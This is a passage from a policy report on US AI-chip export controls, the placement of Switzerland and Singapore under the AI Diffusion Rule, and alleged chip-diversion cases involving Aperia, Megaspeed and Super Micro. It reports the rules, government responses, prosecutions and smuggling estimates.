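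The body would need BIS's permission to train a frontier model at the facility, although the machines would be powerful enough to do it. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. BIS allowed operators to adapt an existing frontier model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. The rule also controlled where the resulting weights could go.

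### The case for the rule

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the market in the most powerful AI systems. BIS's earlier controls addressed the danger that even a few chips could help a hostile country's military. The new rule also covered large clusters in friendly or neutral countries, because BIS believed exporting advanced AI, or the means to produce it, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied state.

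Smuggling was one reason to require a licence everywhere. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. Worldwide licensing would let BIS see where chips were going, and quotas would reduce the number available to smugglers. CSIS treats the quotas as an admission that the United States could not watch every data centre. But the quotas would not have shown whether a particular chip had moved. The small-order exception also left a gap, because ten unrelated front companies could have collected about 17,000 H100s a year if nobody questioned their certificates.

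The administration also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, an aim that national security adviser Jake Sullivan stated in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The country quota alone could not have achieved this, because a middle-tier country that put its full quota of 49,900 H100s into one cluster could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about two months, again assuming 40% of peak speed. The limit on how much validated end users could train and the controls on weights were therefore important to the design.

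BIS's third argument was that a modest quota would reward security, because companies that wanted more chips would have to meet the conditions for validated status. The quota would also have helped American cloud companies. Data-centre developers usually borrow heavily and need tenants quickly, so CSIS expected many in the middle tier to lease their buildings to companies with universal status rather than wait for their own approval. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and according to CSIS the rule would have made it hard for customers to switch, because they would have built their software and trained their staff around American systems.

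### Objections and replies

BIS set the quota in TPP, so it would cover fewer chips as they improved, but the same total number of operations per second. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s, and estimates that the number would fall to about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027. Critics argued that the quotas would lose value as chips improved, but these chip counts overstate the loss.

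The quota shrank relative to the largest data centres. It equalled about half of the largest one in September 2024, but only 3.4% of Colossus 2 in late 2026. The caps for national validated end users fell behind less because they rose eightfold in two years, but the cap for the end of 2026 was still less than a fifth of Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's growth rate for the largest sites, that is a lag of about 17 months instead of the 12 that BIS had planned, although a single training run may not use a whole site.

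BIS could reply that the rule's purpose was to keep the middle tier behind the frontier, and that it had promised to review the quotas annually for the years after 2027. CSIS wanted faster adjustment and proposed revising the thresholds every year. It also proposed an intermediate tier, with larger quotas and quicker approvals, for countries that had already invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

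The rule also risked alienating friendly countries. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argues that it implied a two-tier world order in which a small group dominated the rest, and that it could have the opposite of its intended effect. Defenders could point out that few middle-tier countries were serious competitors at the frontier. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the top tier, including over half in the United States. Some middle-tier countries would have gained from the rule, since buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip.

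A few places stood to lose much more than these averages suggest. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and was heading for about 3,500 by 2027, with nearly half of that designed for Nvidia's newest chips. The American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have taken the company over the 7% limit. CSIS also points out that forbidding a country to compete is politically different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. Resentment at being forbidden could have made the assurances harder to obtain, and BIS needed them because it relied on foreign governments to help stop smuggling.

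Concern about dependence has outlasted the rule. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's international studies institute (FSI), finds that AI debates in many middle powers focus mainly on dependence, market concentration and geopolitical subordination, and less on shared catastrophic risks. A host government might therefore be more interested in a proposal for a neutral safety facility if the facility also gave the country reliable access to computing.

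Resentful customers might also look for other suppliers, but in early 2025 they had few options. CSIS cites a speed of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for the Ascend 910B, a leading AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. It also expected China to use most of its limited production at home. CSIS was more concerned that middle-tier countries might gradually pool their money to develop simpler chips for particular industries, perhaps using RISC-V, an open chip design standard. They might also turn to openly published Chinese models, which were exempt from the American controls on weights and take less computing to use than it takes to train a model from scratch.

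That alternative would have taken years to build, and CSIS expected it to produce a mid-range system rather than a rival to Nvidia. Such a system might have been enough for hospitals, banks and government offices. A neutral host that wanted to train frontier models would still have needed American chips, so it would have had to accept BIS's terms or rent the chips from a company that had.

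## Switzerland and Singapore in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule gave Switzerland and Singapore the same three-year quota as every other middle-tier country. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in that tier. The United States had previously treated both countries more favourably. By January 2025 each had ordered the F-35, the most advanced fighter aircraft the United States exports, and US rules let companies ship AI chips to either country without a destination licence. The US government gave no public reason for putting them in the middle tier.

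### Why Washington left Switzerland out

BIS had published only its two general tests for the top tier, one on preventing diversion and one on using AI for common security interests. It did not explain how any country had passed or failed.

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, complained that the categories were hard to understand. He asked whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. According to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*, he avoided the question when the newspaper NZZ asked him whether Switzerland had been removed from the list of trusted states.

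Switzerland's position outside any alliance is not enough to explain its place in the middle tier, because the list of partners does not follow alliance membership. The explanation would fit the Carnegie Endowment's description of American officials, who it says want the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the most capable systems. But an older US ranking, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, favours Switzerland despite its neutrality. The ranking has four columns for countries that take part in international export control arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, and a fifth for the favoured group A:5. Switzerland has a mark in all five columns, although it refused to join CoCom.

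Twenty-nine countries have all five marks, and 17 of them were in the top tier. The other 12 were Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Türkiye. Nine of those 12 are in NATO. Taiwan, the eighteenth top-tier partner, has only one mark, in the lesser group A:6, which also includes Singapore.

| Country | Military alliance | Older US group | Top tier in 2025 |
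|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | None | A:5 | Yes |
| Austria | None | A:5 | No |
| Switzerland | None | A:5 | No |
| Poland | NATO | A:5 | No |
| Portugal | NATO | A:5 | No |
| Taiwan | No formal alliance | A:6 | Yes |
| Singapore | None | A:6 | No |

The list excluded some countries that belonged to alliances and included some that did not. EU membership did not guarantee a place either, since only ten of the 27 members were on the list.

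Weak export enforcement is harder to test, because the marks show that Switzerland has joined the main arrangements but not how well its officials apply them. However, in October 2023 BIS judged the risk low enough to exempt countries in A:5 and A:6 from its wider licence requirement for chips, and it cited no Swiss failure when it changed that policy in January 2025.

A third possibility is that BIS feared re-exports to China, a concern that CSIS also emphasises. But the rule would have been an odd way to stop smuggling through Switzerland, because it let every buyer there import up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence. The fear makes more sense for Singapore, a trading hub that handles far more electronics.

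A better explanation may be that Washington started from a short list of countries it especially needed. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are essential to making chips. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States, and Ireland and the Nordic countries host large American data centres. Switzerland has American research laboratories but none of these advantages on the same scale. This is an inference, and it does not explain well why Italy and Spain made the list but Portugal did not. BIS's second test may also have counted against Switzerland, which refused in 2022 to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

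### Protests and a lobbying contract

Parmelin's ministry contacted Washington to ask about the classification and try to get it changed before the quotas took effect in May 2025. He argued that the restriction hurt the United States itself, because research at ETH Zurich, the federal technology institute, also produced innovations that the country needed. In April his State Secretariat for Economic Affairs confirmed that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help Switzerland regain full access to AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* cites Swiss newspaper reports that the contract also covered lobbying against the 31% tariff that Donald Trump had just announced on Swiss goods.

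The most detailed protest came from CH++, a Swiss non-profit that campaigns for science and technology. Its *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* converted the quota of 790 million TPP into about 16,500 modern chips a year. It calculated that if the 20 largest Swiss companies each bought 500 chips, they would use 60% of a year's share, leaving little for universities and start-ups. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* then reported 16,500 as the limit for all three years, which made the restriction look three times as tight as it was.

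CH++'s example was also too pessimistic. Each company's order of 500 H100s would have fitted easily within the small-order exception, so all 20 companies could have bought their chips, 10,000 in total, without using any of the quota. The quota would have mattered to a cloud company, a national supercomputing centre or anyone else who wanted several thousand chips at once.

CH++ asked for better treatment on the ground that Switzerland was a reliable partner of the United States with close economic and scientific ties. This is the sort of argument an ally would make, and it did not rely on Swiss neutrality.

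University researchers worried as much about planning as about the number of chips they could get. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL, the federal institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that he was already estimating his needs for the next five years and could not plan without knowing whether chip orders would arrive. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that needed unusually little computing. Salathé expected this to increase demand for chips, because people would find more uses for cheaper models. Rahul Sahgal, who heads the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, warned that the rule could discourage American companies from investing in Swiss research.

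The Swiss government could have tried to double its quota by giving Washington formal assurances. No country appears to have done so by late July 2025, when the list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was still blank. By then there was little reason to, because BIS had decided in May not to enforce the rule. That decision freed the whole middle tier at once, so it is weak evidence that the Swiss campaign worked.

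### What the quota meant for Alps

Switzerland's most important public AI machine is Alps, which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) unveiled in the autumn of 2024. It has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 Grace Hopper chips. Each joins a general-purpose processor to an AI processor of the H100 generation, so for export purposes it scores about the same as an H100:

10,752 × 15,832 TPP ≈ 170 million TPP

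Alps did not count toward the three-year quota because BIS counted only chips exported after the rule took effect in January 2025. A second machine of the same size would have used 21.5% of the quota, leaving room for about 39,000 more H100s. Without the quota, CSCS would have needed more than six years of small orders to get the chips for a second machine.

Replacing each GH200 with one Nvidia B200 would have taken almost half the quota, because a B200 uses more than twice as much quota as an H100. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, associate director of CSCS, told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for the time being but that lasting restrictions could affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had not set any quotas for those years.

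Alexander Ilic, head of ETH Zurich's AI Center, expected in 2025 that Switzerland would need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. If Alps is the starting point, that means 215,000 to 1,075,000 H100-equivalents. A quota that stayed at the 2025 level for ten years would have supplied about 166,000, less than even the low estimate. The high estimate is below Colossus 2's current capacity.

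Alps is therefore a large research computer but well short of frontier scale. If CSCS stopped all other work on Alps and ran every chip at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the machine would take about nine months to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS began to treat a model as frontier. The Swiss institutes used Alps to train Apertus, a language model published openly in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of BIS's threshold.

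### ICAIN and shared computing

Switzerland also wanted to share its computing power abroad. In January 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Its partners include Data Science Africa, the European AI research network ELLIS, and the Finnish centre that runs the LUMI supercomputer. ICAIN aims to give researchers who lack large computers, especially in poorer countries, access to machines, data and expert help for projects of public benefit.

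ICAIN is the closest thing Switzerland has to a neutral computing facility, but it has no supercomputer of its own. It depends on computing time its members set aside on machines they built for other purposes. One of these machines, Alps, must also serve Swiss universities and the national weather service.

If CSCS reserved 1% of Alps for the network, ICAIN's users would have the equivalent of 108 chips running all year, or about 940,000 chip-hours. That is useful for adapting an existing model to a local language or analysing medical images. Training the larger version of Apertus on that share would take nearly five years at 40% of peak speed. Even the whole of Alps would give ICAIN only 0.7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

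Pooling machines does not reduce ICAIN's dependence on American suppliers. Alps runs on Nvidia chips and LUMI on AMD chips, and both companies are American. ICAIN can widen access to hardware that its members already own, but they would need new American chips to add capacity.

### Singapore's placement and its American clouds

The reason for Singapore's placement is easier to guess. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, writing for Asian companies in the spring of 2025, describes the middle tier as an attempt to control countries and intermediaries that could help buyers get around earlier restrictions, including by what it calls "grey routing". Investigators were already looking at sales through Singapore. The country's close defence ties with the United States, whose warships and aircraft have used Singaporean bases under a 1990 agreement, did not outweigh that concern.

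Singapore's government responded less publicly than Switzerland's. Ministers said in early 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their links with Singapore to evade them. Switzerland took a similar position during the Cold War, claiming an independent policy but trying not to profit from the embargo. In May 2025 the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that talks with Washington covered both tariffs on medicines and access to advanced AI chips. Singapore and Switzerland were now both discussing chips with the United States while it taxed their exports.

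In Singapore, the quota was a bigger threat to companies that build data centres for customers across South-East Asia than to the national supercomputing centre. The centre had installed a machine with only 320 H100s, which it could have replaced under the small-order exception. Switzerland's Alps had about 34 times as many AI chips. King & Wood Mallesons gives the examples of a bank considering loans for chip purchases and a business that rents out chips by the hour.

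The chip quotas would have held back both countries even if they had more electricity. Singapore limits new data centres because land and power are scarce, but in 2024 it planned to make room for at least another 300 megawatts. At the power efficiency of Colossus 2, that would run about 355,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the country's quota.

American companies had an easier way to put chips in Singapore. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud data centres there, and Amazon announced in 2024 that it would invest another S$12 billion in the country by 2028. Under the rule's 7% limit, a company with universal validated status and a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 of them in Singapore, more than the country's quota for all other licensed buyers combined. Singapore's government relies on the same American companies for many of its own systems, and its February 2025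 budget set aside S$150 million to work with large cloud providers on helping local businesses use AI.

The middle tier might have made little practical difference to a Singaporean hospital or bank, which could still have rented the computing power it needed. But companies under direct US jurisdiction would have owned more of the country's computing capacity.

Singapore's leaders have long said that they will not choose between the United States and China. China is the country's largest trading partner in goods, and the United States is its largest foreign investor. Singapore has had more choice in software than in hardware. AI Singapore, the national programme that develops the language model Sea-Lion, built earlier versions on American models from Google and Meta, then in November 2025 released one built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It could switch because companies in both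 countries publish models that anyone can download. No Chinese company offered a comparable replacement for the Nvidia chips in Singapore's data centres.

### Sovereign computing and the Swiss neutrality vote

The Swiss continued to argue about their dependence on foreign technology after the quotas ended. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud service knocked out several websites. The chief of the Swiss armed forces, Thomas Süssli, had also criticised the army's use of Microsoft products on security grounds, in a letter published by the online newspaper Republik. Supporters of "sovereign AI" wanted the state to own more of the technology the country relied on.

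Swiss public spending was modest. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* reports around CHF 100 million for Alps, CHF 20 million through 2028 for the initiative that produced Apertus, and about CHF 10 million a year for management and electricity. Singapore had set aside the equivalent of CHF 1.3 billion for AI projects, although that figure covers a wider range of work.

Salathé called for much larger investments and criticised the government for cutting research budgets, but he considered it "completely impossible" for a small country to control every level of the supply chain. The Federal Chancellery was more cautious and doubted that Switzerland could sustain the cost of infrastructure and specialist staff. It also pointed out that open models such as Apertus depend on volunteers to maintain them.

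Some researchers proposed that countries pool their AI resources. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London suggested a federation of national AI systems that would share data and machines. A separate group wanted an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. Either plan might help smaller states train better models and negotiate as a larger customer. Members would still buy most of their chips from Nvidia, whose products are used in 90% of the world's AI models, according to Swissinfo.

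In 2026 the debate overlapped with an older one about Swiss neutrality. Pro Suisse, a campaign group, and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party had launched an initiative to write a stricter definition of neutrality into the constitution, mainly because they objected to Switzerland's adoption of EU sanctions against Russia in 2022. The initiative had no clause on AI or computing, but eleven days before the vote Ibrahim (2026) asked in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether a country that depended on the US and China for AI and cloud services could still be neutral.

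The initiative's proposed ban on sanctions mattered most for technology. According to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), it would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures against circumvention. The ban would not have affected chip controls against China in peacetime, but in a war over Taiwan it would have stopped Switzerland from joining American or European sanctions on Chinese buyers.

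Even then, Switzerland's trade in chips would have remained restricted. The initiative allowed measures to prevent companies from getting around other states' sanctions. Bern could have stopped sanctioned goods from passing through Switzerland without adopting the sanctions itself, much as it tried to do in 1951. A yes vote would not have changed US law, so Nvidia would have needed the same licences as before.

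On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters rejected the neutrality initiative. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that every canton voted against it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland remained neutral and would continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case.

Switzerland's freedom to join American sanctions in a crisis gives the United States more reason to trust it as the host of a neutral computing facility, but gives China less. Swiss diplomats have hoped to be trusted by both, and Swissinfo's *Why China's approach to AI intrigues Switzerland* describes an ambition to become a bridge between East and West in AI. A stricter neutrality rule would have made Swiss behaviour in a war easier for Beijing to predict, but it might also have lost Switzerland the American goodwill that the facility would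 need to get its chips.

Google and Anthropic have been drawn to Switzerland and its researchers, but Zhang (2026), in *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, reports concern that military neutrality could restrict AI companies' access to lucrative foreign defence markets. A host that excluded military work to stay neutral would therefore lose some commercial customers.

### Two bargaining positions

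Trade is Switzerland's weakest point in talks with Washington. The US tariff on Swiss goods rose to 39% in August 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Council, about 18% of Swiss goods exports went to the United States, and the additional tariffs applied to some 60% of those, or around 11% of all Swiss goods exports. That autumn the Financial Times reported that Bern had offered to buy more American weapons and energy, including enriched uranium, and had promised new investments.

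A joint statement in November 2025 set a 15% tariff ceiling but did not settle the dispute. In March 2026 the United States opened two investigations into Swiss trade practices, one into industrial overcapacity and the other into imports of goods made with forced labour. The Swiss Federal Council strongly rejected the forced-labour allegations while trade negotiations continued (*US additional tariffs*, 2026). By the end of June, Spiegelman (2026) reports, Switzerland was preparing to accept more American standards for cars and medical devices and to adjust its public procurement. The business federation economiesuisse wanted the 15% ceiling upheld in return (*US Tariffs The Swiss Economy Needs Legal Certainty*, 2026).

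Switzerland cannot reuse the concessions it makes for lower American tariffs when it negotiates for chips. It can still argue that its universities and the American laboratories in Zurich would suffer if their researchers lacked computing power. However, the companies that run those laboratories also have plenty of chips in the United States.

Singapore had less to fear from tariffs. The United States sold more goods to Singapore than it bought from there, and in April 2025 Trump set Singapore's tariff rate at 10%, the lowest he offered any country. BIS also wanted Singapore's police and customs officers to help find diverted chips, which gave the government reason to expect that US officials would listen to it. But BIS needed that help because of the same chip traffic that made Singapore look risky.

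Singapore's other advantage is that some of the largest American technology companies have invested heavily there and want to keep supplying their own data centres. Their interests only partly overlap with Singapore's, since the destination licence requirement of November 2026 exempts them but not their Singaporean competitors. Switzerland, which had much less to offer as a computing hub, was not subject to that requirement.

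## Chips diverted through Singapore, 2024 to 2026

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia's sales figures drew suspicion to Singapore. Reuters reports that Singapore accounted for 18% of the company's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, more than any country except the United States. That seemed far too much for a city with so little room for data centres. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, American officials began to investigate whether it had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), members of Congress singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries unwilling to act against shipments to China.

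Accounting explains most of the gap between the revenue Nvidia attributed to Singapore and the goods delivered there. Nvidia sorted revenue by customers' billing address, and said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices while the goods almost always went elsewhere. For example, a multinational might place all its Asian orders through a Singapore office and have the servers delivered to Malaysia or Taiwan. On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue and went mainly to major enterprises and the government.

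For the following financial year, Nvidia instead sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. Companies based in the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98% of the total, leaving 2% for companies from everywhere else, including Singapore. Most of the revenue billed there a year earlier had therefore probably come from the local offices of foreign companies.

None of these figures shows how many chips smugglers moved. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, so deliveries of slightly under 1% could still have been worth more than $1 billion. A bigger difficulty is that companies such as Dell and Super Micro build Nvidia's chips into servers. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) explains that these companies sell the servers to data centres, sometimes through intermediaries. By the time a Singaporean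 trader buys a server from Dell, Nvidia may already have recorded the chips as a sale to Dell. Diverted servers could therefore be missing from the Singapore total, even though it included billions of dollars of lawful trade.

### The case against the server buyers

Singapore's criminal case began with an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were being sent to Malaysia, and perhaps on to an unknown destination. The government has said that no foreign state asked it to investigate. Police and customs officers carried out raids in late February 2025 and arrested several people. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three men with one count of fraud each. Two were senior managers at Aperia Cloud Services, a Singaporean technology company. The third, a Chinese national, controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life.

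Prosecutors allege that the men lied to American suppliers about who would use the servers. Chua (2025), in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, reports that the first charge against the two Aperia managers concerned Dell. On 6 March they received a second charge, for allegedly assuring Super Micro that the servers would go only to the authorised end user. The third man allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user and would keep the servers and lease them to other companies.

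A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. The servers had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the servers probably contained items under US export control, but he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information.

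In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring to mislead Dell. In July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life. By then the alleged false statements spanned November 2023 to February 2025. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) names the Taiwanese company Asus as a third supplier that Aperia allegedly misled.

Aperia's former chief executive faced 11 charges after a hearing on 6 July. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that he and the three Aperia companies will contest all of them. Their lawyers described the transactions as commercial deals that had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. BIS had rewritten its chip controls in October 2023, weeks before the first alleged false statement. But confusion about American rules would be a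 weaker defence if prosecutors could prove that Aperia knew it would not be the end user and told its suppliers otherwise.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, who had held senior posts at two companies that purportedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that he is accused of consenting to money laundering by both companies. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, the 917 would have contained about 7,300. Five people and six companies now face charges, which prosecutors still have to prove.

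### Why Singapore charged fraud

As Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told Parliament in February 2025, Singapore enforces multilateral export controls but not unilateral ones, such as the American chip rules. Sending an H100 from Singapore to China without a BIS licence is therefore not in itself an offence in Singapore.

Fraud by false representation, however, is an offence in Singapore, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Dell and Super Micro are subject to American law and have to know where their servers are going, so they ask the buyer to name the end user. If the buyer lies, Singapore can prosecute the buyer for fraud. The American rule explains why the supplier cared about the answer, but the court does not have to enforce that rule.

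Singapore could use its ordinary criminal law to punish importers who broke their promises about re-export, whereas Austria had to amend its foreign trade law in the 1980s before it could do so.

This approach suits a country that does not want to take sides. Singapore has not had to copy the American list of controlled chips or name China as a forbidden destination. The same offence would cover a buyer who deceived a Chinese supplier about goods under Chinese export control. However, the government expects companies to take other countries' controls into account, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

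A fraud law applies only to people who deceive someone. A buyer who told Dell that the servers were going to China would probably lose the order without committing fraud. If a supplier never asked about the end user, there might be no false statement to prosecute. A data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese company would commit fraud only if it had assured the supplier that it would not do so.

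The host of a public AI facility would have the same gap in its law. It could prosecute the operator for lying to Nvidia, but not for an honest decision to sell the chips or move them abroad. To guarantee that the chips stayed, the government would need to require it in a statute, a licence or the facility's charter.

Evidence is also hard to gather, because police checking a declaration made in Singapore may need the seller's records from the United States and delivery records from Malaysia or beyond. The Megaspeed investigation ran into this problem. Shanmugam said in 2025 that Singapore had the laws it needed, but that no country could deal with an international chain of events alone.

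### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud-computing company with data centres in Malaysia. Authorities in both countries have investigated it for suspected diversion, but prosecutors have not included it in the Aperia case.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over potential export control violations. According to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department later requested the case from Commerce and was still conducting a criminal investigation in November 2026.

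Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, on suspicion of false declarations in the purchase of servers. It learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The check was voluntary, and Singaporean officials took part.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations, and asked for information about Super Micro, the supplier. The ministry says Super Micro gave limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September,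 but says it has received little help.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, for which she received a stern warning and was banned from re-entering Singapore. Investigations continue into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025.

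Megaspeed is under suspicion partly because of a gap in its inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023, but that Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so, worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price, could have gone to China, but some could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not counted.

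C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, says that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The headquarters test would have applied to the company if its ultimate parent had been Chinese. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable US and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

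Reports about Megaspeed often mix two suspicions. One is that chips physically went to China, which American rules prohibited without a licence. The other is that the company rented out chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, which those rules generally allowed until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Proof that Megaspeed rented out chips in this way would not establish that any went to China.

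On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a week after it imposed a licence requirement on chips for Singapore. The seven companies now need a licence for anything under US export control, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred. A data-centre company in a neutral state can therefore lose its supply of chips before any court has ruled on its conduct.

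The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated that his government did not enforce American export controls. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the prime minister described talks on sharing information and on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". He said of Singapore's requests to Washington, "Not all of it was forthcoming." Singapore is offering the United States more access than Switzerland did during the Cold War, while leaving enforcement to American officials.

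### The Super Micro indictment

In an American case from March 2026, prosecutors allege diversion on a much larger scale. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder. Two were arrested and the third remains a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

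According to the indictment, the accused directed executives at an unnamed South-East Asian company to order servers from Super Micro. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went first to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the South-East Asian company. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them allegedly went to China in three weeks in April and May 2025.

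The $2.5 billion is the value of all the purchases, so it is not a proven amount of smuggling. But even the three-week figure exceeds the $390 million in the Singapore fraud case.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects 12 cases from indictments and press investigations and converts them into H100-equivalents. The four largest are these:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value |
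|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 5,600 | 5,600 | $140 million |
| All 12 cases | 157,000 | 282,000 | not totalled |

The Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life rows add up to the Singapore prosecutors' figure of $390 million. Together they represent about 15,600 H100s, almost a third of Singapore's planned three-year quota under the AI Diffusion Rule, but they make up less than 6% of the alleged total. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 89%. The evidence for the Megaspeed row is much weaker because it consists of press reports of missing inventory rather than an indictment.

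### Estimates of the whole trade

Other smuggling must have gone undetected, and researchers have tried to estimate it in two ways. One method scales up the known diversions to account for undetected ones. The other estimates how many controlled chips dealers sell in China, where selling them is legal.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based its estimate of chip smuggling mainly on evidence from the Chinese market. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and combined them with other reports in a probability model. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were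 smuggled in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

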